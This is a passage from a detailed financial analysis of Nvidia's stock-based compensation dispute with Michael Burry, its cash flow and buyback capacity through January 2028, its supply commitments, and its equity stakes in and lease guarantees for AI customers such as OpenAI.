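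### The dispute with Michael Burry

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crisis, argued that Nvidia's buybacks had only offset the dilution from stock compensation. His fund had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, according to Oninvest. Burry put the true cost of the dilution since 2018 at $112.5 billion, compared with the $20.5 billion Nvidia had reported as stock compensation (Shanthi M, 2025, *Michael Burry Tears Into Nvidia After Q3, Flags Gaping Accounting Holes*). By his reckoning, this halved "owner earnings", the profit that really belongs to shareholders (AllMind AI, *Nvidia just clapped back at Michael Burry. Read the chip titan's response*).

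Nvidia answered with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. In a passage quoted by The American Bazaar, the company put its buybacks since 2018 at $91 billion and said that Burry "appears to have incorrectly included RSU taxes". RSUs, or restricted stock units, are shares promised to employees who stay for a set time. Nvidia also objected in the memo to mixing up employee grants with the performance of the buyback program. Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reports that Burry stood by his analysis.

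Nvidia's total is correct. Its cash spending on buybacks from the start of fiscal 2019 to October 2025 adds up to $91.3 billion.

Its explanation of the $21.5 billion gap also fits what Nvidia paid in taxes on employees' shares. Nvidia paid $14.0 billion in fiscal 2021 through 2025, and roughly another $6 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026 if it paid at an even rate. That leaves about $1.5 billion for fiscal 2019 and 2020, which is plausible because the shares were worth far less then.

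Burry's decision to count the taxes can be defended, because withholding shares has the same effect on Nvidia's cash and share count as delivering them and buying the same number back. If 100 of an employee's shares vest at $150 each and the tax rate is 35%, Nvidia withholds 35 shares, delivers 65 and pays the tax authorities $5,250 in cash. It could instead deliver all 100, let the employee sell 35 on the market to pay the tax, and buy 35 on the market for $5,250. The company would end up with the same cash and the same number of shares. Tax payments are not purchases under the buyback program, so a total of buybacks should exclude them, but an estimate of what stock compensation costs should include them. Until fiscal 2022, Nvidia's accounts recorded withheld shares as treasury stock, the same category it had used for shares it bought back.

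The larger error in Burry's figure is that he counts all buyback spending as a cost of paying employees, even though some of it reduced the share count.

A fairer estimate counts only the cost of keeping the share count level. For fiscal 2024 through 2026, the years with most of the spending, Nvidia paid $17.7 billion in taxes on employees' shares. Buying back the remaining new shares at each year's average cost would have taken another $40.3 billion. Subtracting the $1.5 billion that employees paid in through a discounted share purchase plan leaves about $56 billion. Burry's method gives $102 billion for the same years, and Nvidia's reported expense was $14.7 billion.

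Burry was right that the reported expense was far below what shareholders gave up. It was low because accounting rules value most awards at the share price on the day the company grants them. The shares that vested in fiscal 2026 were worth an average of $39 when Nvidia granted them and about $152 when employees received them. Nvidia based its expense for these shares on a value of roughly $5.7 billion, but they were worth $22.2 billion when employees received them.

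The accounting rule can reasonably be defended as a way to measure what Nvidia promised its employees. An employee who accepts shares instead of cash takes the risk that the price will fall, and Nvidia's accountants did not foresee its later gains. If the price had fallen, the reported expense would have overstated the cost. Even so, existing shareholders ended up with a smaller part of a company that had become much more valuable.

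The adjustment lowers Nvidia's earnings substantially, but by well under half. Nvidia earned $222.7 billion in fiscal 2024 through 2026. Replacing the reported stock compensation expense with the $56 billion estimate lowers that total by about $42 billion, or 19%, before any effect on Nvidia's own taxes. Using the value of RSUs on the days they vested, $45.5 billion over the three years, lowers it by 14%.

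Nvidia's objection to mixing stock grants with buybacks is sound when judging the buyback program, since employees would have received their shares anyway. But it doesn't answer the complaint that stock compensation cost more than the reported expense.

Six months after the dispute, Nvidia began including stock compensation in the adjusted profit figures that it, like many technology companies, publishes beside the official ones. Until fiscal 2027 the adjusted figures had left it out entirely. They still count it at the grant-date value, but the gap between that value and the market price is smaller for awards that have yet to vest than for the shares that vested in fiscal 2026, which had almost quadrupled in value. In April 2026 employees held about 200 million unvested awards, with an average grant-date value of $109 a share. At September's price of $229.25 these would be worth $46 billion,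 about twice their grant-date value.

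## Nvidia's cash flow and what the chip business needs

Nvidia earned $183.3 billion on revenue of $293.7 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, so its future earnings could plausibly cover most of the $235 billion.

| Quarter of fiscal 2027 | First (to April 26) | Second (to July 26) | Third (to October 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81.6 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
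| Gross margin | 74.9% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Operating income | $53.5 billion | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Net income | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |

Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the cost of making the products. Operating income also subtracts research, sales and administration. Data centers brought in about 93% of October-quarter sales. Blackwood (2026) concludes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia's results depend mainly on demand for AI infrastructure.

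Net income was higher than operating income in the April quarter, even though Nvidia pays about 17% of its profit in tax, because Nvidia owns shares in other companies. Accounting rules count a rise in the value of those shares as profit even if Nvidia sells none of them. These gains came to $15.9 billion in the April quarter and $7.8 billion in the July quarter. They had almost disappeared by the October quarter, when earnings per share were $2.70 with such gains and other special items and $2.68 without them. As a result, net income grew by only 9% that quarter while operating income grew by 22%. Operating income excludes these gains, so it is the better guide to what Nvidia can spend on buybacks.

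### Why profit and free cash flow differ

Nvidia's free cash flow fell from $48.6 billion in the April quarter to $21.3 billion in the July quarter, although its profit rose. The table, based on Nvidia's cash flow statements, shows the steps from profit to free cash flow.

| | April quarter | July quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion |
| Gains on shares in other companies | −$15.9 billion | −$7.8 billion |
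| Stock compensation, depreciation and other noncash items | +$4.4 billion | +$2.9 billion |
| Increase in what customers owe | −$2.2 billion | −$22.3 billion |
| Increase in inventory | −$4.4 billion | −$5.8 billion |
| Increase in prepaid expenses and other assets | −$1.0 billion | −$5.5 billion |
| Increase in what Nvidia owes suppliers, tax authorities and others | +$11.2 billion | +$2.9 billion |
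| Cash from operations | $50.3 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Capital spending | −$1.8 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| Free cash flow | $48.6 billion | $21.3 billion |

Most of the fall came from customers paying later. Nvidia records a sale on delivery but receives the cash when the customer pays. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the change to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain investment-grade customers, those that credit agencies consider unlikely to default. On July 26, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, or 60 days of sales, compared with 45 days in April. At 45 days, they would have owed about $48 billion, so longer terms account for about $15 billion of the increase in the amount owed since April, and higher sales account for the other $7 billion.

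Nvidia should still collect most of the missing $27 billion of free cash flow, so Ehsan (2026) overstates the problem in *Nvidia's Blockbuster Quarter Has One Ugly Loose End* by saying it "vanished". But the longer terms make Nvidia a lender to its customers, and it can't spend the money on buybacks until they pay. The jump from 45 to 60 days only happens once, but after that, every extra $10 billion of quarterly sales still ties up another $6.6 billion in unpaid bills.

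Payments to suppliers create a similar gap. Nvidia pays for memory and other components months before it sells the finished systems, but it subtracts their cost from profit only at the sale. In the July quarter it was building up inventory for Vera Rubin, its new generation of AI systems. It had also put off some costs in the April quarter, including taxes, so that quarter's cash flow looks better than it was. The average of the two quarters, about $35 billion, is more realistic than either, but it is still $9 billion less than the $44 billion a quarter that the buyback timetable requires.

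### Cash, securities and debt

On July 26 Nvidia held $22.44 billion in bank deposits and investments that turn into cash almost immediately. It held another $34.1 billion in bonds and similar debt securities, which it can sell within days at a fairly predictable price, bringing the total to about $57 billion. Including its $42.8 billion of shares in listed companies raises the total to about $99 billion, but these shares are a much less dependable reserve because they would probably lose value in the same AI downturn that would make Nvidia need the money.

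Nvidia's cash and debt securities had risen from $50.3 billion in April only because the company borrowed. It issued $25.0 billion of notes in the July quarter, which raised its total debt from $8.5 billion to $33.4 billion. Without the notes, its cash and debt securities would have fallen by about $19 billion.

Nvidia says the notes are for "general corporate purposes", and borrowed money can't be traced to a particular use. But in the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia had enough free cash flow to pay for either its buybacks or its stakes in other companies without borrowing, but not both. Its free cash flow was $69.9 billion. It spent $45.3 billion on buybacks and dividends, $4.5 billion on taxes for employees' shares, and about $35 billion on shares in other companies, after subtracting what it sold.

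### Research, equipment and acquisitions

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia's spending on research and equipment grew more slowly than its cash flow, which gives some support to the idea that the company is running out of good investments.

| First half of the fiscal year | 2026 | 2027 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90.8 billion | $177.8 billion | 96% |
| Free cash flow | $39.6 billion | $69.9 billion | 77% |
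| Research and development | $8.3 billion | $13.4 billion | 62% |
| Capital spending | $3.2 billion | $4.5 billion | 42% |
| Buybacks | $23.8 billion | $39.0 billion | 64% |

Nvidia's research spending grew almost exactly as fast as its buybacks, so there is no sign that it cut one to pay for the other. A 62% increase is also very fast for research spending. Research depends on hiring skilled engineers and giving them enough computing power, so a company can't usefully double it just because sales have doubled.

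Nvidia has also committed to more research spending than its yearly figures show. As of July, it had committed $29 billion to cloud computing services and $25 billion to data centers it had yet to start leasing, with some leases running up to 20 years. It uses cloud services and data centers to design and test chips and to develop its own AI models. Only about $12 billion of the $54 billion is due before the end of fiscal 2028.

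Nvidia designs chips but leaves most of the manufacturing to other companies, which pay for the factories. Its capital spending is therefore small, at less than 3% of revenue in the July quarter. Many of its largest customers have large capital spending because they have to build the data centers that house its chips.

Nvidia spent only $298 million on acquisitions in the first half. It also paid $2.9 billion in the July quarter under its December 2025 deal with Groq, but it classifies that payment as financing, so free cash flow excludes it. Its next purchase is Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nvidia's November results, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), list the agreement without a price.

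Nvidia may not be able to make all the large acquisitions it can afford. It abandoned its purchase of Arm after regulators objected, and it has become far more powerful since. It could therefore have spare cash even if it wants to buy more companies.

### Supply commitments

Nvidia's supply commitments have grown much faster than its spending on research or buybacks. They were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's commentary for that quarter. They reached $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July, mainly because of orders for memory. By October 25 they were $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers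 at $540 billion, so nearly three-quarters are for supply.

A supply commitment is a promise to buy a certain quantity of parts or manufacturing capacity in the future. Under a strict "take-or-pay" contract, the buyer pays whether or not it collects the goods. Looser contracts let the buyer postpone or cancel an order if it pays a fee or covers the supplier's costs so far. A total such as $390 billion can include both kinds, so Nvidia might be able to back out of all the contracts for considerably less.

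It would be a mistake to subtract the $390 billion from the cash available for buybacks. If demand holds up, Nvidia will use the parts in products it sells, and their cost is already part of the gap between revenue and gross profit. At a gross margin of 71.5%, each dollar of revenue needs 28.5 cents of parts and manufacturing. On that basis, $390 billion would support sales of

390 / 0.285 = $1,370 billion

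This is a rough figure, since the price of memory may change and Nvidia has costs that these contracts don't cover. But it is far more than the $871 billion of revenue that Nvidia has forecast for the 15 months to January 2028, so Nvidia is also buying for fiscal 2029. The supply commitments are better evidence of its confidence than the repurchase authorization, because Nvidia would lose money by backing out of them.

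On July 26, Nvidia had supply commitments of $92 billion for the second half of fiscal 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028, $88 billion for fiscal 2029 and $12 billion for later years. The products it expects to sell in the second half of fiscal 2027 cost only about $66 billion to make, so some of the remaining parts will presumably sit in inventory until fiscal 2028. Even if Nvidia eventually sells everything, those parts will use up cash before they bring in any revenue.

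If demand falls, Nvidia has to take parts it can't use, pay to cancel orders or persuade its suppliers to wait. It also has to record a loss on whatever it no longer expects to sell at a profit. This happened on a small scale in the April quarter of 2025, when the US government restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations, which reduced its gross margin by about 10 percentage points. The next quarter it reversed $180 million of the charge.

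The H20 was one product in one country. If Nvidia instead had no use for a fifth of its $390 billion of supply, and that part lost half its value, Nvidia would lose $39 billion, or about 60% of its profit in the October quarter. It could easily survive this, but its revenue would already be falling. It could sell some of the memory to other companies, though probably at a low price, because a drop in orders from such a large buyer would itself push memory prices down.

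### Sources and uses of cash to January 2028

The 70 weeks from September 28, 2026 to January 30, 2028 cover the last four weeks of the October quarter, a 14-week January quarter, and all of fiscal 2028. For the January quarter, Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, a gross margin of 71% to 72%, and operating expenses of about $11 billion. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that in November Kress raised her forecast of fiscal 2028 revenue growth to 75% from 70%, which would bring the year's revenue to $741 billion.

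Nvidia's revenue has recently exceeded its short-term forecasts. The company forecast $91 billion for the July quarter and reported $96.2 billion, then forecast $108 billion for the October quarter and reported $115.8 billion. These results are only weak evidence about fiscal 2028, because a company can forecast the next three months largely from orders it already has.

The guidance case in the table below uses the 75% forecast. It assumes gross margin stays at 71.5%, operating expenses rise by half to $54 billion, and tax is 17% of profit. It also assumes 70% of after-tax operating profit becomes free cash flow, about the same proportion as in the first half of fiscal 2027.

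The plateau and slump cases are hypothetical and much weaker than Nvidia's forecasts. In the plateau case, sales stay at the January quarter's weekly rate throughout fiscal 2028, gross margin is 70% and operating expenses are $48 billion. In the slump case, fiscal 2028 revenue is 30% lower than in fiscal 2027, operating expenses are $44 billion, and losses on unwanted parts reduce gross margin to 60%. The tax rate and the 70% proportion are the same in all three cases. Amounts are in billions of dollars and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

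| September 28, 2026 to January 30, 2028 | Guidance | Plateau | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2028 revenue compared with fiscal 2027 | +75% | +14% | −30% |
| **Revenue over the 70 weeks** | 907 | 649 | 462 |
| Cost of products, including supply | −257 | −191 | −165 |
| Operating expenses, mostly research | −68 | −62 | −58 |
| Income tax | −99 | −67 | −41 |
| Unpaid bills, inventory, prepayments and capital spending | −145 | −99 | −60 |
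| **Free cash flow** | 338 | 230 | 139 |
| Buybacks as planned | −235 | −235 | −235 |
| Dividends at 25 cents a quarter | −36 | −36 | −36 |
| Taxes on employees' shares | −13 | −13 | −13 |
| Stakes in other companies and support for customers | −27 | −27 | −27 |
| **Surplus or shortfall** | +27 | −81 | −172 |
| Half of free cash flow | 169 | 115 | 70 |

The line for stakes and support covers only what Nvidia had promised by July and assumes it won't have to pay out on any guarantee. The table leaves out the price of Hugging Face and about $2 billion of excise tax.

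The $235 billion is more than half of free cash flow in all three cases. For half to be enough, free cash flow would have to be $470 billion, or 97% of after-tax operating profit in the guidance case. Free cash flow was about 109% of after-tax operating profit in the April quarter but only 40% in the July quarter. For the ratio to reach 97%, customers would have to start paying much faster, or Nvidia would have to stop building up inventory, which is unlikely while sales are growing by 75% a year.

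Returning more than half of free cash flow would not break Huang's June pledge, which set only a minimum. In the guidance case, buybacks and dividends would take 80% of free cash flow, compared with 46% over the previous three fiscal years. Nvidia could meet the pledge in that case with only $133 billion of buybacks.

In the guidance case, Nvidia can pay for the whole plan without borrowing, but its $27 billion surplus is small for a company of its size. Continuing to buy stakes in other companies at the pace of early fiscal 2027 would turn that surplus into a shortfall of nearly $50 billion. With the other guidance assumptions unchanged, Nvidia needs revenue growth of about 60% in fiscal 2028 to break even. Growth of 40%, which Wall Street was expecting in August, would leave it about $35 billion short. It could cover that gap from its $57 billion of cash and debt securities, but this would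 use up most of them.

In the plateau case, the $81 billion shortfall is larger than the whole reserve. Nvidia could borrow the full amount, and lenders would probably agree. Its debt would rise to about $114 billion, less than half of its after-tax operating profit for fiscal 2028. It could also buy back shares more slowly. After its other payments, it would have $154 billion for buybacks, or almost $29 billion a quarter. That is about a third less than its timetable requires, but well above the roughly $20 billion it spent in each of the first two quarters of fiscal 2027.

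In the slump case, Nvidia would have only about $63 billion for buybacks, a little over a quarter of the plan. Its directors would have little reason to borrow the remaining $172 billion, which would raise its debt to almost two years of its reduced profit while it was still negotiating with suppliers over parts it didn't need. The estimate of free cash flow is especially uncertain in this case. Customers would be paying off earlier bills faster than they ran up new ones, which would bring in cash, but parts that Nvidia had already agreed to buy would keep arriving.

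Nvidia has less freedom to cut its other spending. It has contracts with its suppliers and lenders, and cutting research would weaken its future products. It could eliminate the dividend, but that would save only $36 billion. Buybacks are by far the largest item that Nvidia can reduce without breaking a contract or harming the business, so it would probably cut them first.

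## Nvidia's stakes in its customers and guarantees for them

In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent more on shares in other companies ($42.4 billion) than on its own ($39.0 billion). Many of those companies buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from cloud companies. Nvidia also supports customers in ways that cost it nothing at first, mainly through guarantees, which are promises to pay another company's obligations if that company does not.

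This table draws on the quarterly report that Nvidia (2026) filed in August.

| Form of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shares it already owns | $99 billion | Already paid, though the amount includes price gains |
| Shares it has promised to buy | $25 billion | $18 billion by January 2027, if certain conditions are met |
| Guarantees, including those signed in August | $108.5 billion | Only if a customer defaults |
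| Cloud capacity it must rent if nobody else does | $36 billion | From fiscal 2028 |
| Data center leases it plans to pass on to others | $20 billion | From fiscal 2029, unless others take them over |

The investor Tunguz adds up Nvidia's stakes, supply commitments, guarantees and leases to get $581 billion. This total is hard to interpret because it combines shares that Nvidia could sell with payments that it may never have to make.

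### Shares in other companies

Nvidia's holdings grew from about $40 billion in January 2026 to $99 billion in July. It bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion and recorded $23.7 billion of gains, so rising prices account for about 40% of the increase. About $48 billion of the July total was in listed companies, but temporary restrictions kept Nvidia from selling $36.9 billion of that. The rest of the holdings were in private companies and infrastructure funds, which have no daily market price. Nvidia generally values private companies at what it paid and adjusts the value when similar shares are sold.

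Press announcements do not reliably show how much Nvidia has paid. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in stages as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centers. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 results call still describes the equity as only "potential". In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $30 billion investment from Nvidia. Nvidia had also agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a deal that included Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia systems. In January 2026 Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips.

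Nvidia's July report gives only totals for its stakes, so outsiders can't tell how much of each "up to" sum it has paid. The portfolio also includes stakes in infrastructure financiers and the chipmaker Intel, although Tunguz describes all of it as stakes in customers.

### How the Ohio guarantee works

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports PORTS-Pike, a data center campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy provides the land, the power connections and the shell (the building without its computers). OpenAI will rent the space under 20-year leases and must pay the rent and electricity costs. The tenant's parent company is the first guarantor of those payments.

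The value of a 20-year lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay, and OpenAI doesn't have a credit rating that would satisfy lenders. Nvidia therefore promised SB Energy to cover part of the loss if OpenAI defaulted, up to a total of $105 billion. According to the guarantee contract, which Nvidia attached to its August filing, the landlord would sign the leases only if Nvidia made this promise. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

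Nvidia doesn't owe anything yet. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease for that part of the campus begins. SB Energy plans nine phases and expects to finish the first in fiscal 2029. The main payment also can't come due until the data center is ready for service. The contract defines another payment for a lease that ends before then, but Nvidia has blacked out that payment's terms. In November Kress said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

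If OpenAI defaults on a finished phase, Nvidia can take over the lease and use the building itself, or have the landlord look for another tenant while Nvidia covers certain costs. It can also start a sale of the building, or pay the landlord's loss under a formula that Nvidia has also blacked out. In a simplified example, if Nvidia guaranteed $12 billion on one phase and the landlord recovered 70% of that by selling the building, Nvidia would pay $3.6 billion. If all nine phases were finished and the landlord recovered 70% of the full $105 billion, Nvidia would pay $31.5 billion.

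OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it may be unable to if it has just defaulted on its lease. The guarantees shrink as OpenAI pays its rent, and they end early if it earns a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia is exposed to OpenAI's credit through its Ohio guarantee, because by Nvidia's own description a tenant default triggers payment and the guarantees cover "defined portions of lease and power payments". The buildings serve as collateral that limits the loss. Dina (2026) argues in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia is instead backing the value of the data centers. The contract's title, "Residual Value Guaranty", supports this reading, and the amount that a building fetches does affect the landlord's loss, but payment still depends on a tenant default.

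OpenAI would be most likely to default in a slump in AI demand, when this collateral would be worth least because few other companies would want a huge data center. But land and power connections keep their value much longer than chips, and the guarantee doesn't cover the chips.

### From $250 billion to $118 billion

The first version of the plan was much larger. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion of financing for chips. By August Nvidia had reduced its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

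Part of the reduction may be only a delay. The signed guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia has an option to support another 3.75 gigawatts (Nvidia, 2026). At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add $93 billion and bring the total to $198 billion. But Nvidia can see how OpenAI's finances develop before deciding whether to take on more risk.

Nvidia also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It will therefore own shares in both the landlord and the tenant, supply the computers and guarantee part of the rent. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose money in all four roles.

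Nvidia's maximum exposure under its guarantees had reached $118 billion by October 25, and it had made no payments on them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion is for OpenAI's data centers. The remaining $13 billion or so is almost four times the $3.5 billion that Nvidia guaranteed for other companies in July. Those earlier guarantees cover data center leases of smaller cloud companies, which have set aside $712 million that would cover some of Nvidia's losses.

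### How guarantees appear in the accounts

Nvidia's balance sheet shows almost nothing for these promises. Nvidia treats the $3.5 billion of cloud guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults, and records them at roughly their expected cost. If a partner had a 2% chance of default and Nvidia would then lose 40% of the $3.5 billion, the expected cost would be $28 million. Nvidia describes the actual value as "not significant". If a partner's finances worsened, the expected cost would rise and Nvidia would record a loss before it paid any cash.

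Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees after the July quarter ended, so they appear only in a note to the accounts. They are capped at $105 billion, which is more than the $91.3 billion of total liabilities on Nvidia's July balance sheet.

The July reports pushed up the price of Nvidia's credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a default, according to an investor quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. The yearly cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for five years rose from $40,000 to $82,000. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the higher price implies a chance of default of at most about 1.4% a year (0.82% divided by 0.6). Lenders thought the risk had doubled but was still small, and they were reacting to a proposal more than twice as large as the guarantee Nvidia signed.

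### A dollar's round trip

Suppose Nvidia invests $1 in a startup, which spends it all on Nvidia's chips. With a 75% gross margin, a 17% tax rate and no other costs, the result is as follows.

| | Sales | Profit | Cash | Shares owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new shares in the startup | none | none | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| The startup buys chips | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | none |
| Nvidia pays to make the chips | none | −$0.25 | −$0.25 | none |
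| Nvidia pays tax | none | −$0.13 | −$0.13 | none |
| **Total** | **+$1.00** | **+$0.62** | **−$0.38** | **+$1.00** |

Nvidia reports a dollar of sales and 62 cents of profit, but it has 38 cents less cash than it started with, because it spent 25 cents making the chips and 13 cents on tax. In return, it holds shares in the startup that it records at a dollar. If the startup fails, Nvidia writes off the dollar, which turns the profit into a loss of 38 cents before any tax relief.

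The cost of an investment in a customer depends on whether Nvidia could have sold the chips to somebody else. If Nvidia had spare chips, the investment created a new sale, and only 38 cents of each dollar invested was at risk. If chips were scarce, another customer would have paid cash for them, so the investment added nothing to sales and Nvidia gave up a dollar of cash for a dollar of risky shares. Critics therefore can't fully argue both that an investment inflated sales and that it put the whole dollar at risk. In August Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints", which suggests that at least some of the sales it financed replaced sales to other customers.

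The round trip also distorts free cash flow, which includes the money from the chips but excludes the money spent on the shares. In this example, free cash flow rises by 62 cents while Nvidia's cash falls by 38. Under Huang's pledge to return at least half of free cash flow, Nvidia would then owe shareholders another 31 cents, and paying it would bring the total fall in cash to 69 cents.

In practice, a dollar that Nvidia invests in a startup may bring back less than a dollar of sales, because the startup also spends money on salaries, buildings and other suppliers. But the startup can use its new equity to borrow several more dollars and spend those on chips, in which case Nvidia's dollar supports more than a dollar of sales.

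A guarantee can support sales without any cash from Nvidia. If the $350 billion proposed in July would have paid for the chips for all 10 gigawatts, the first 4.25 gigawatts would need about $150 billion of chips. Nvidia would earn about $93 billion on them at the margin and tax rate above. That is somewhat less than its maximum loss on the guarantee, but the loss would come near the maximum only in a complete failure that left the buildings worthless.

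Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds (the $36 billion in the first table) work similarly. A cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent capacity on them, typically for six years. The cloud company can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, which reduces Nvidia's obligation, and Nvidia may get part of the revenue. If no other customer wants the capacity, Nvidia has to keep renting it.

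### The objection to circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular. They object that Nvidia's money makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is, and that the financing would fail at the same time as demand. In a slump, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its stakes in customers would lose value, customers would pay late, and guarantees would come due. An ordinary lender to AI companies would suffer some of these losses, but it wouldn't also lose sales in its main business.

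Telecom equipment makers are the usual precedent. In the late 1990s Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy their equipment. By 2000 Lucent had committed about $8 billion to such financing, roughly a quarter of a year's revenue. It agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which offered wireless internet connections to office buildings. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more, and it still owed Lucent about $700 million. Many other telecom companies failed around the same time. Lucent lost far more from the collapse in orders than from its bad loans. Its yearly revenue fell by more than half from 2000 to 2002.

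The size of Nvidia's commitments makes the comparison with Lucent worrying. Its $118 billion of guarantees equals about 28% of the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027, and its stakes come on top of that. But Lucent was short of cash and had to borrow heavily, while Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, a maximum loss on every guarantee would cost Nvidia less than two quarters of profit. Much of the fiber that telecom companies laid also sat unused for years, whereas AI companies are short of computing power. That shortage could end quickly if AI companies can't earn enough to pay for the computing they use.

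Tunguz argues the credit risk is growing because a larger share of Nvidia's sales goes to companies much weaker than the hyperscalers. In the July quarter, data center sales to hyperscalers grew 13% from the previous quarter, while sales to everyone else grew 25%. He expects Nvidia to finance more of these buyers and says Nvidia's slower bill collection already shows this.

The slower payments are weak evidence for Tunguz's argument, because Nvidia gave the longer terms to investment-grade customers, and most AI startups aren't investment-grade. The sales trend also reversed in the October quarter, when hyperscaler sales grew by 23% and other data center sales by 18%, based on the figures in secwatch.observer's summary. Tunguz is right about the direction over a full year, though, since sales to the other customers nearly tripled while hyperscaler sales rose by about 70%.

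### Nvidia's reply and the size of the effect

Nvidia responds that it is removing a bottleneck. It says in its August filing that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand but can't get long-term contracts and cheap loans because they lack strong credit ratings. Land and power are also scarce and take years to secure. Nvidia expects its largest customers to keep arranging their own sites and says it will support others only at "exceptional sites" where it can see customer demand.

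Huang answered fears of an AI bubble in November 2025 by describing three simultaneous shifts in computing, according to VectorShift. In August 2026 he pointed to the number of buyers, saying that a single lab had been "driving the buildout" a year earlier but that several labs and many startups now were. Having more labs as customers makes Nvidia less dependent on OpenAI, but all of them would suffer if AI services earned less than investors expect. Nvidia still estimates that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributes a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue by renting from cloud companies.

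Nvidia also wants other investors to provide more of the financing. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers, who aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. These agreements may not lead to any financing. If the investors do lend on their own judgment, that will be some evidence that the projects make sense without Nvidia's help. However, the agreements allow Nvidia to guarantee the value of the buildings for part of some projects, and loans backed by such guarantees would be much weaker evidence.

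Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much its stakes inflated sales. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on stakes in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue. If all of that money had immediately returned as chip orders that Nvidia would not otherwise have received, its revenue without those orders would have been $135.4 billion. With the same adjustment to the previous year's revenue, growth would have been 51% instead of 96%.

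Such a large effect is unlikely, since some of the money went to companies that buy few or no chips and customers spend only part of what they raise. But the calculation leaves out borrowing by customers and Nvidia's promises to rent cloud capacity, so it isn't a strict upper limit. Most of Nvidia's sales clearly don't depend on its own money, though a substantial part of its recent growth might. The Ohio guarantee can explain very little of that growth, because the first data center it covers won't open until fiscal 2029.

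### What this means for the buyback

Nvidia expects to finish its $235 billion of buybacks by January 30, 2028, the day before the start of fiscal 2029, when the first Ohio guarantee should take effect. The buybacks and guarantees therefore hardly compete for the same cash, but Nvidia will have spent the money before its largest guarantees begin. If OpenAI defaulted in 2030, Nvidia would have to pay from its earnings at the time, its remaining savings or new debt. Taking over the leases would let it spread the cost over many years.

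When Nvidia buys back shares, each remaining share bears more of this risk. The maximum loss on the guarantees, $118 billion, is $4.89 for each of Nvidia's 24.1 billion shares, and would be $5.10 if Nvidia bought back a billion of them. Both amounts are about 2% of September's share price of $229.25, so the loss would matter much less to shareholders than the fall in chip sales that would probably accompany it.

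Paying out the cash may keep Nvidia from investing it badly. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it on bad ones unless they pay it to shareholders. Money Nvidia spends on its own shares can't be invested in a weak customer mainly because that customer will order more chips. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on other companies' shares in six months, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, which gives its shareholders some reason to want that restraint.

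Buybacks do little to limit Nvidia's guarantees, however, because Nvidia can sign a guarantee without spending cash. Buybacks may even make the guarantees less valuable by weakening the finances that landlords and lenders rely on when they accept them. Nvidia can stop buying back shares at any time, but a guarantee on an Ohio lease can last 20 years.

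## Purchases since September and the change of chief executive

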